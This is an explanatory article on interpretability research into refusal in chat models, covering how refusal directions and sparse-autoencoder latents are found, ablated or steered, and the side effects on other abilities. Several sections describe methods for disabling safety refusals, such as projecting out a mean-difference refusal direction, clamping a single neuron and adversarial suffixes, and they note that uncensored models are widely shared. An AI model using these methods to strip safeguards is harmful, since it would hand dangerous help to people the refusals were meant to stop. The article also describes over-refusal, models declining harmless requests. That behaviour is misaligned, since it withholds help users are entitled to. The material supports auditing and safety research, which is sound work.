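# Ablating a single safety feature in a language model: side effects, distributed refusal and backup mechanisms

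## What does it mean to ablate a feature?

Ablating part of a neural network means removing that part's contribution while the network runs, then comparing the output with the network's normal output. In a language model, the part may be a feature, which is a property the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful". Much of this work is about refusal, in which a chat model declines to help with something dangerous or abusive. If one feature is responsible for refusal, ablating it should stop the model from refusing.

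In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for a libellous article about a U.S. president's supposed heroin habit. The model declined at first, but it wrote a tabloid exposé after they removed one feature.

Removing a feature does not always work this well. The model may stop refusing but also lose the ability to write coherently or do arithmetic, because the feature served other purposes too. It may keep refusing because other features also produce refusals and the researchers removed only one. Or the article may still not appear because later parts of the network make up for the loss, or because a separate program reads the output and blocks it. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell a model that refuses through a second feature from one whose later layers have compensated.

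### Tokens, layers and learned refusals

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position, which is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

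Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network) then processes each position by itself. Neither overwrites the stream; each reads from it and adds its own output. If x is the vector at one position on entering a layer, then

x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

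x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities. Ablation is practical because the stream is a running sum, so a researcher can subtract one term and let the rest of the computation continue.

A transformer has no component built for refusal. Developers train the behaviour in after the model has learned to predict text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. Which of these a model did depended heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about firing circuits for pyrotechnics, but refused to give the same information when the phrasing hinted at ill intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer gets no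 reward however helpful it is, while a partial answer or a useful redirection can be rewarded well. A model trained this way can respond safely without refusing, which complicates any experiment that counts only refusals.

### Finding a feature to remove

The simplest way to locate a feature is to subtract averages. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream, and took the mean vector for each set. The difference between the means is

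v = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

and dividing v by its length gives a unit vector r, the candidate "refusal direction". Averaging washes out most of what varies within each set, such as topic and sentence length, and leaves what separates one set from the other.

The difference between the two sets of prompts depends on how researchers choose them. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, which differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses them, and they concede that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, which holds harmfulness closer to constant. Both groups call their result a refusal direction, but the two methods need not produce the same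 vector.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no such choice of prompts. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Leaving aside a constant offset, it writes an activation h as

h = Σ aᵢdᵢ + error

Each entry i, called a latent, has a fixed decoder direction dᵢ and an activation strength aᵢ that changes from token to token and is usually zero. The error is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents for Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini. Only 32 latents could be active at a time.

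The dictionary has many more entries than the stream has dimensions because of superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap. Superposition is also the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is meant to separate the overlapping features, but how well it does so is open to dispute. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A latent with a tidy description may therefore not correspond to anything the model uses.

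### Two ways of taking it out

With a direction r in hand, the researcher projects it out:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that component from h. Since r has length 1, h′·r = h·r − h·r = 0, so the whole component is removed regardless of what produced it. The operation therefore changes h for every input where h had a nonzero component along r, including harmless inputs.

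With an SAE latent, the researcher sets its strength to zero and leaves the others alone. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, rebuild the activation from the remaining latents and then add the original error back. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

h′ = h − aᵢdᵢ

If the error were left out, the experimenter would be replacing the real activation with an imperfect copy, and could not tell damage caused by the ablation from damage caused by the copying. Where aᵢ is zero, h′ equals h, so the ablation changes nothing.

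A two-dimensional toy example shows how much the operations can differ. Latent 1 represents refusal and has direction d₁ = (1, 0). Latent 2 represents something unrelated but has an overlapping direction, d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). There is no error term.

| | Latent 1 active (a₁ = 2, a₂ = 5) | Latent 1 silent (a₁ = 0, a₂ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (5, 4) | (3, 4) |
| After projecting out d₁ | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
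| After zeroing latent 1 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |

Projection removes the first coordinate completely, but it also distorts the second input, which had nothing to do with refusal. Such overlap is one way superposition causes side effects. Zeroing the latent does not change the second input, but the first input keeps a component of 3 along d₁, so any later layer that reads that direction will still get a nonzero value.

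The operations also usually differ in how much of the network they cover. Arditi and colleagues project the direction out throughout the network, so no layer can put it back, whereas an SAE applies at a single place, and later components can write similar information into the stream again. Comparisons that ignore this difference can mislead. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, Luo and colleagues found that ablating a large group of latents at one layer looked more efficient than pushing along a refusal direction at every layer, but pushing along the direction was more efficient when they confined both methods to the same layer.

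### Steering

Ablation takes away what is there. Steering pushes the activation somewhere chosen by the experimenter, either by adding a multiple of a direction, h′ = h + αr, or by clamping a latent to a fixed value c:

h′ = h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

Setting c = 0 gives ablation, but adding a direction and ablating it test different things. When Arditi and colleagues added their vector to the activations of Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is evidence that the direction is sufficient for refusal, but only removing it can test whether it is necessary.

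Some experiments that look like ablations are really steering. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the activations of selected latents by a negative number, which makes them negative instead of zero. If refusal then fails, this shows that negative activations can suppress refusal, but not that setting the latents to zero would have done so.

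Steering can also strengthen refusal, but it can make the model refuse safe prompts too. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped one latent in Phi-3 Mini to a high value, refusals of unsafe prompts on the WildGuard benchmark rose from 58% to 96%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% to 68%.

### What researchers measure afterwards

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. How to interpret it depends on the prompts, because safety training aims for a high rate on harmful requests, while a high rate on harmless ones, often called over-refusal, is a defect. The usual way to count refusals is a crude software search of each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses phrase matching alongside a quicker proxy, which compares the probability that the response will open with a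 typical refusal word against the probability that it will not. Yeo and colleagues warn that one token is a poor proxy for a behaviour that unfolds over whole sentences.

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that receive a response judged harmful. It can be lower than 100% minus the refusal rate, because a model that answers a harmful request with gibberish has neither refused nor complied. It can also be higher, because a model can refuse and then help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a response that declined to name an injection dose but then gave details of how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such responses. Anthropic therefore reports a "harmless response rate", which counts both refusals and safe redirections as successes. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response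 rate of 94.67% and an over-refusal rate of 0% on benign prompts. Both figures exclude the effect of the additional safeguards around the model in production.

Papers often call harmful compliance the "attack success rate", but they don't all define it the same way. Prakash and colleagues define it as the share of harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse. Arditi and colleagues, when they compare their method with other attacks, count only the responses that a classifier marks as successful. The two rates may therefore measure different things.

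The classifiers also make mistakes. Yeo and colleagues report that Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, often gives low risk scores to incoherent or irrelevant text, so it can rate a broken model as safe. Luo and colleagues found the opposite error. After they ablated Gemma 2 9B very heavily, only 31% of its outputs were coherent, yet their version of Llama Guard labelled some of the incoherent ones unsafe. A human annotator read 30 such outputs and found all of them degenerate. Luo and colleagues therefore count a response as harmful compliance only if it is both unsafe and coherent.

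Even that was not enough for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. In one setting, the rate of coherent harmful compliance was 47.7% when measured with Llama Guard, but 0.8% with a second classifier trained to check whether a response actually carries out the request. Whether the ablation counts as successful therefore depends on which classifier is used.

The remaining measure is coherence, or whether the model still produces sensible language. Luo and colleagues screen for very short or repetitive outputs. Yeo and colleagues measure cross-entropy loss on ordinary text, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. A model that writes fluently but can no longer do sums could pass both tests, so most papers add benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Arditi and colleagues use several such metrics and call each of them flawed.

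### Why anyone would remove a safety feature

The scientific reason to ablate a feature is to test a causal claim. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can show that information about harmfulness is present, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale, and the stronger claims require intervening on the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. Under O'Brien and colleagues' pragmatic definition, a feature "mediates" refusal if intervening on it reliably changes refusal. The feature may also have other functions, and other features may mediate refusal too.

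A more practical reason to ablate a feature is to remove needless refusals. Wang and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B Chat would not explain how to "kill the lights" in a room, apparently because of the verb. They computed a false-refusal vector from harmless prompts that sound harmful, and ablated it. Compliance with a hard set of such prompts, measured by the absence of refusal phrases, rose from 14.8% to 100%. But compliance with harmful prompts also rose, from 2.3% to 46.1%, because the vector overlapped with the one for justified refusals. They fixed this by subtracting the overlapping part before ablating. Compliance was then 65.6% on the harmless prompts and 3.1% on the harmful ones, so the method gave up some of the gain in helpfulness but kept nearly all of the safety. The modified model explained how to find the light switch and still refused to write a password cracker.

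Ablation is also a way to audit a model. A developer about to publish a model's weights has reason to find out how much of the model's refusal behaviour depends on a single internal feature, and Arditi and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that current safety training is brittle. Prakash and colleagues, who also present their work as a step towards auditing, found that some latents that matter for refusal are inactive until others are removed, a form of self-repair that makes it harder to compile a full list of them.

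Some people want to remove a model's safeguards, and anyone who has the model's weights can alter them. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, from which someone had deliberately stripped the safety behaviour. These were published between January 2024 and March 2026, and there were also 8,164 compressed copies. The methods in use include suppressing refusal directions, retraining and merging models together. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to such models, and classified a quarter of these applications as explicitly malicious. All of these methods act on refusal as the weights encode it, so they don't remove any external filter that a deployment has.

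## When is removing one feature enough to stop refusal?

In many open chat models, researchers have disabled most refusals by removing a single direction, and the models went on answering test questions about as well as before. Suppressing a refusal direction is also a common way to strip safeguards, which suggests that it usually works.

### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their developers had used different kinds of safety training, so the result does not depend on one company's method. Arditi and colleagues computed a separate direction for each model from that model's activations.

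To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, they projected it out at every layer and token position while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these instructions. With the direction removed, the models refused much less often and wrote responses that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it at one layer while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused requests they would normally have helped with.

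A direction that accompanied refusal without contributing to it should have failed both tests. However, the researchers had picked each direction from many candidates because it did well on the same two tests with a separate set of prompts. They describe the work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to find the best direction. It shows that each model has a direction with these effects, but not whether there are others.

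A model might also stop refusing because the ablation has broken it, but the benchmark scores make that unlikely here. In the largest model of each of the five families, accuracy on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

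Some evidence from an unaltered model also suggests that the refusal direction matters in ordinary use, not only when an experimenter erases it. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually meaningless to a human reader, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Arditi and colleagues found one that worked on the smallest Qwen model and measured how closely the model's activations aligned with the refusal direction. Alignment was high for harmful requests and stayed high when they added a random suffix of the same length, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless requests. They tested only one suffix on one model.

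Even smaller interventions can work. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that forcing one neuron to an extreme value disabled refusal in seven models about as often as removing the refusal direction did. Forcing a neuron to an extreme value is steering, not ablation.

### A direction can be a sum of many latents

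It is tempting to conclude that refusal is one feature, and that an SAE with a latent for it would let a researcher switch refusal off by zeroing that latent. This doesn't follow, because a refusal direction r contains whatever differs between the two sets of prompts behind it. Written in terms of an SAE's decoder directions, it may look like

r ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_k d_k

where k is large and no single term dominates. Suppose that 100 latents contribute equally and that their directions are perpendicular. Each then has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with r, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Projecting r out removes the refusal-related part of all 100 contributions at once. Projecting out one latent's direction from a vector that lies along r leaves 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the vector's component along r.

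The measured figures for Gemma 2 2B are close to this. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE latents by how much more active they were on harmful than on harmless instructions, then rebuilt the refusal direction from the top-ranked ones. The first latent had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the true direction, the top eight reached 0.30, and the top 64 reached 0.51.

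They then ablated each rebuilt direction at every layer. With few latents, most of the model's responses stayed safe. With 32 or more, the ablation worked about as well as removing the original direction, and at 64 only about one response in ten was still safe. So a direction that matched the original rather poorly was enough to disable refusal. Presumably the original also contains differences between the two sets of prompts that are unrelated to refusal, and disabling refusal doesn't require removing them.

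The number of latents did not determine how well ablation worked. Galichin and colleagues also built a direction from 64 latents selected in the same way from the base model (the model before chat and safety training). Only five of these were also in the first set. Ablating this direction left about 70% of responses safe.

### Intervening on sets of latents

Removing a small set of latents might stop refusal when removing one does not. Yeo and colleagues looked for such sets in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each harmful prompt, they selected 20 latents, multiplied their activations by a negative number, and used a classifier to check whether the model carried out the request. They used 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they also removed the refusal direction, which they regard as the upper bound for latent-based methods.

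Yeo and colleagues' best selection method found sets of latents that reliably weakened refusal in both Llama and Gemma. A simpler rule, based only on similarity to the refusal direction, worked on Llama but failed on Gemma. Choosing the wrong latents could also damage a model's other abilities. When they picked the latents whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 62.2% to 23.2%.

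With the better selection, the side effects were about as large as those of removing the direction, though the two models differed. Lower loss is better. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Measure | Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | 20 latents made negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the model's own responses | Gemma 2 2B | 0.291 | 0.337 | 0.310 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.224 |
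| Loss on general text | Gemma 2 2B | 2.852 | 2.944 | 2.891 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.840 | 1.869 | 1.960 |
| GSM8K accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| ARC accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | 73.7% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% | 81.1% | 77.6% |

Intervening on the latents did less damage than intervening on the direction by every measure in Gemma, but more by every measure in Llama, where the gap on GSM8K was tiny.

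Because this experiment used steering, it doesn't show what zeroing the same latents would do. Yeo and colleagues also selected the latents on the same prompts they used for evaluation, because they wanted to explain refusals they had already observed. A fixed set of 20 latents might do much worse on new prompts.

Prakash and colleagues did set latents to zero, in the same two models, and again chose a separate set for each prompt. Out of 861 harmful prompts, the ablation stopped refusal on 70% in Llama but only 33% in Gemma. Across all prompts, the sets contained 110 different latents in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Galichin and colleagues also needed 32 latents to match the direction in this Gemma model, Gemma 2 2B, so there is little sign that a single SAE latent controls its refusals.

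### Cases in which one latent mattered

The clearest success with a single latent comes from a very small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs of the same size on the model's activations, one on general web text and one on chatbot conversations. From each SAE they took the latent closest to the refusal direction and projected its decoder direction out at every layer. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the latent from the conversation-trained SAE reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction did. Removing the latent from the web-text SAE was less effective.

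This is probably because harmful requests are rare in web text, so an SAE trained on it with about 33,000 latents is unlikely to learn one for them. Its closest latent was for mentions of harm in general. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the conversation-trained SAE did. A finding that refusal is spread over many latents can therefore reflect the SAE as much as the model.

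This result does not show that zeroing one latent is enough to stop refusal. Kissane and colleagues took a direction from the latent and projected it out, which removes more than zeroing the latent would. They counted refusal phrases and read some of the outputs, but did not score the responses for harmfulness. They also note that a model this small isn't very competent at harmful tasks even when it complies.

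In *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Deng, Nie and colleagues (2025) used single latents for a different purpose, to reduce refusals of harmless requests. They added the decoder directions of individual latents to Llama 3.1 8B's activations and sorted the latents by their effect. Some made the model comply with harmful requests, some made it refuse too much, and some kept both problems low. According to the abstract, intervening with one latent of the last kind reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, and did so better than earlier methods based on ordinary directions.

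The useful latents mostly concerned sentence structure, while those that led to harmful compliance included some for symbols and special characters. Neither group looks like a representation of refusal. Adding a direction can evidently shift refusal even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to decide whether to refuse.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines what a single latent can control when refusals are admissions of ignorance. Asked about recent events, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes makes up an answer and sometimes declines, nearly always with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". One latent was active in all 147 refusals, but also in about half of the 402 wrong answers, and its decoder direction points towards the tokens that begin this phrase. Kazei added that direction once, just before the response began, on 30 questions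 that the model had previously got wrong. At a high enough strength, the most likely first token became a refusal opening in all 30 cases.

Only about a third of the resulting responses were refusals. In the others, the model began with the cautious phrase but then answered. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, also led to refusal about a third of the time. The latent thus seems to control the opening token, while the rest of the response depends on how the model continues from there. Latents for hedging and apology were also active during refusals, but steering along the apology latent's direction never made the model open with an apology.

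A strong push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers, which is suggestive but isn't an ablation. Kazei also found two other directions with almost the same effect as the latent's, and the three lay between 50 and 81 degrees apart. Whether any of them is the same as the direction for refusing harmful requests is untested.

### Conditions that affect the outcome

The evidence for single directions is much stronger than the evidence for single latents. One problem with latents is that they depend on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random starting values, shared 30% of their features. One training run might produce a latent that captures most of refusal, while another produces several that each capture part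 of it. If ablating "the refusal latent" doesn't stop refusal, the result is therefore weak evidence about the model until someone repeats the experiment with a different SAE.

Ablating a direction at every layer has the best chance of stopping refusal, but ablating it at one layer can also be enough. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, removed the refusal direction at a single point in four models of between 2 and 24 billion parameters. This cancels what all the earlier attention and MLP layers have written along the direction. They then applied the projection separately to the outputs of individual layers' attention and MLP components. Treating between 28% and 48% of the earlier components reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of the single-point ablation. Ablating the direction at one layer can thus work because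 it removes the combined contributions of many components, whereas ablating a latent with a small share of that direction removes less.

Whether removing one feature is enough also depends on the type of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) finds that one vector captures refusals of harmful requests across different tasks, whereas mistaken refusals of harmless requests follow directions that vary with the task. Removing the shared vector corrects mistaken refusals only incidentally, and disrupts justified ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) finds that even justified refusals fall into several categories with different directions, although steering along any of them has a similar overall effect. Testing on only one category may make refusal look simpler than it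 is.

Models also differ in how well removing the refusal direction works when there is a system prompt, which a standard test would sometimes miss. In a second evaluation, Arditi and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). With the refusal direction removed, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of the requests without the system prompt and 22.6% with it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 72B hardly changed, at 79.2% and 78.0%.

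Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, but further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that the wording alone didn't explain the gap between the two families. They may respond differently to system prompts in general. Whatever the cause, the same ablation of the same model can appear to work almost completely or hardly at all, depending on the system prompt.

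Siu and colleagues also applied the projection only to the components outside their main set, and the results differed between models. Harmful compliance was almost absent in Gemma 2 2B (1.6%) and Phi-4 Mini (3.3%), but reached 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3 4B, so in the latter two models the remaining components also carry a usable part of the refusal signal. Siu and colleagues leave open whether this redundancy comes from architecture, training or size. All of these experiments used open-weight models, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their own result may not extend to larger or proprietary ones.

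## Why can removing a safety feature damage other abilities?

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so projecting out one also removes part of some others. In a large model, this overlap alone should cause very little damage. Larger losses can occur because the ablated SAE latent is also active on text unrelated to refusal, because the intervention pushes activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, or because the SAE's imperfect copy has replaced the original activation.

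### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose that an activation is a sum of features, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where each wⱼ is a unit vector and fⱼ is the strength of that feature. Projecting out w₁ subtracts from every other direction whatever part of it lies along w₁:

wⱼ′ = wⱼ − (wⱼ·w₁)w₁

The squared length of the remainder is 1 − (wⱼ·w₁)². The angles between the surviving directions change as well, because

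wᵢ′·wⱼ′ = wᵢ·wⱼ − (wᵢ·w₁)(wⱼ·w₁)

A simple example has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. Shi and colleagues use this example, and very small networks trained on artificial data sometimes learn this arrangement. Let w₁ = (1, 0) stand for refusal, w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for French and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for arithmetic.

Projecting out refusal sets the first coordinate to zero, which leaves (0, 0.87) for French and (0, −0.87) for arithmetic. Each vector's squared length falls from 1 to 1 − (−½)² = ¾. The two vectors now point in opposite directions, and their dot product falls from −½ to −½ − ¼ = −¾.

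To see how this affects the rest of the network, suppose a later layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's original direction and setting negative results to zero. In the table, each active feature has a strength of 1, and refusal is never active.

| Active features | Activation before | French and arithmetic readings before | Activation after | French and arithmetic readings after |
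|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 and 0 | (0, 0.87) | 0.75 and 0 |
| Arithmetic | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 and 1 | (0, −0.87) | 0 and 0.75 |
| Both | (−1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 |

After the ablation, the reading is weaker but still correct when only one feature is active. When both are active, they cancel, so a sum in French gives the same activation as a text that is neither French nor arithmetic, and no later layer can distinguish them. Before the ablation, the two activations differed only by a negative component along the refusal axis, which the projection removed. Zeroing an SAE latent for refusal would have changed none of these rows, because the latent would have been inactive in all of them.

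The effect of such cancellation depends on how often the features occur together. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that point in opposite directions along a single line, as they do here after the projection. A purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. But if each feature is active independently with probability p, a suitable nonlinear readout fails only when both are active, which happens with probability p², or one input in 10,000 when p is 1%. Benchmarks of French and arithmetic might therefore both come out almost unchanged, even though the model could no longer do arithmetic in French.

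### The same calculation in thousands of dimensions

Two dimensions exaggerate the problem. For N unit directions in n dimensions, a lower bound on total overlap that Shi and colleagues give implies that the average squared dot product between two different directions is at least

(N − n) / (n(N − 1))

With N = 3 and n = 2 this is ¼, as in the example. The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. With 100,000 features in that many dimensions, the value is about 0.00023, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.015. If the features were spread as evenly as possible, projecting one out would remove about 0.02% of a typical other feature's squared length.

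The small overlaps of many active features do not add up to much either. Suppose 100 features are active with strength 1, and their overlaps with the refusal direction, each about 0.015 in size, are equally likely to be positive or negative. Most of the overlaps then cancel, and their sum has a typical size of √100 × 0.015 = 0.15, in a vector whose length is about 10. So if removing a refusal direction lowers a model's score on some test by a tenth, evenly spread overlap is an unlikely explanation.

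Feature directions in real models are probably not spread evenly. In small models trained on correlated data, features that often occur together can have directions that partly align, which can help the network reconstruct them. Ablating the refusal direction would remove 36% of the squared length of a feature that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. The features most likely to overlap with refusal are presumably those for danger, crime, medicine and law. That would fit the one consistent loss that Arditi and colleagues found, which was on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that includes some sensitive questions.

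The size of a vector's component is also a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on concept vectors in a model from Anthropic, where one component typically held only 6 to 7% of a vector's variance. When the experimenters replaced that component with the matching one from a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the other, much larger part. Ablation could therefore do harm even when it removes only a small part of another feature, if later layers rely on that part.

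### Latents that are active on unrelated text

Zeroing an SAE latent affects the model only on inputs where the latent is active, so the side effects depend on which inputs those are. In a common type of SAE, a latent is active whenever w·x + b is above zero, where x is the model's activation and w and b are learned values. This means the latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat both a human concept and a latent as sets of inputs, and ask when the two sets can match. One of their illustrations shows a latent that is active on both tigers and cars.

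They prove that a single latent of this type can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates all of the concept's examples from everything else in the data. Harmful requests may well fail this condition. A request for help poisoning someone has a lot in common with a question about treating poisoning, and harmless questions like this may surround the harmful ones on several sides. A latent that covers all the harmful requests would then also cover some harmless ones, and zeroing it would change how the model processes both.

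Several latents together can do better than one, because each can exclude different unwanted inputs. But even a group fails if a harmless example lies inside the region that the harmful examples span. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a latent looks mixed only relative to the concepts that people have named. It may follow a single pattern that has no word in English. This makes no difference to an ablation, because the latent is active on the same inputs either way.

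Deleting a neuron can damage other abilities even when the features' directions don't overlap. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, and deleting one neuron removes half of the squared length of each feature's direction. Projecting out one feature's direction would leave the other intact, so the damage comes from removing a neuron instead of a direction.

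### Abnormal activations and imperfect copies

During training, each layer adjusts to the activations that earlier layers produce, so there is no reason to expect sensible output when an experimenter supplies very different ones. The clearest measurements come from image generators. Shi and colleagues describe a study of methods that erase a concept from such a model by multiplying the relevant SAE latents by a negative number. At the median setting, between 44.7% and 100% of the altered activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE. A judge model found visual defects in 43.1% to 61% of the images, compared with 2% and 1% for the two unaltered generators.

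The same study then used the latents only to find the parts of an image that contained the unwanted concept, and replaced those parts by other means. For one of the methods, the share of defective images fell from 57% to 16.3%. The latents evidently located the concept well enough, and most of the damage came from the strength of the intervention.

Ablation is gentler than this, but it can also produce abnormal activations. Suppose the component along a refusal direction is usually about −5 on harmless text and +5 on harmful text. Projection sets both to 0, a value that later layers may rarely have received. Zeroing a latent is less likely to cause this problem because most latents are already zero on most tokens, though this latent may never have been zero while the same set of other latents was active.

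The other possible cause is the SAE's reconstruction error, if the experimenter does not add it back. O'Brien and colleagues measured its effect in Phi-3 Mini by replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, without any steering. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from law to mathematics, fell from 68.8% to 66.5%. Accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, rose from 82.5% to 85.7%, and the TruthfulQA score rose by about a point.

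Those are small changes from one SAE at one place in a small model. Discarding reconstruction errors at several places can have a much larger effect, and it severely disrupted the model's performance in one study that Shi and colleagues review. The errors are also systematic. Contexts that a small SAE reconstructs badly tend to be difficult for a larger one too, so training a larger SAE may not remove the problem.

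### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

The best-known measurements of lost ability come from an experiment that strengthened refusal rather than removing it. O'Brien and colleagues tested how making Phi-3 Mini refuse more affected its scores on standard benchmarks. They ran the benchmarks with one refusal latent clamped to 10 and then to 12, and with a second refusal latent clamped to 12. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question.

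| Intervention | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| First refusal latent, lower clamp | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| First refusal latent, higher clamp | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |
| Second refusal latent, higher clamp | 57.5% | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| Both latents, higher clamp | 26.0% | 53.2% | 8.3% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's benchmark responses, so refusing to answer doesn't explain its lower scores. Scores fell in every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics, and not only in subjects such as law or history, where a question might sound dangerous. On MMLU, the model still answered in the right format, but it was strongly biased towards option C, and many of its answers had little to do with the question.

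Amplifying a latent that wasn't about safety also caused losses. The researchers found a latent, active during a refusal, that makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. Amplifying it could reduce benchmark scores by more than amplifying refusal did. The model followed instructions poorly and hallucinated, at one point attributing the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to Alan Turing.

The philosophy latent also interfered with refusal. In a sample of 250 prompts, refusals of unsafe requests fell from about 58% to 34%, while refusals of safe ones rose from about 6% to 30%, so the model barely distinguished between the two. Since a philosophy latent can have these effects, the damage from amplifying a refusal latent is only weak evidence that refusal and general ability share a mechanism.

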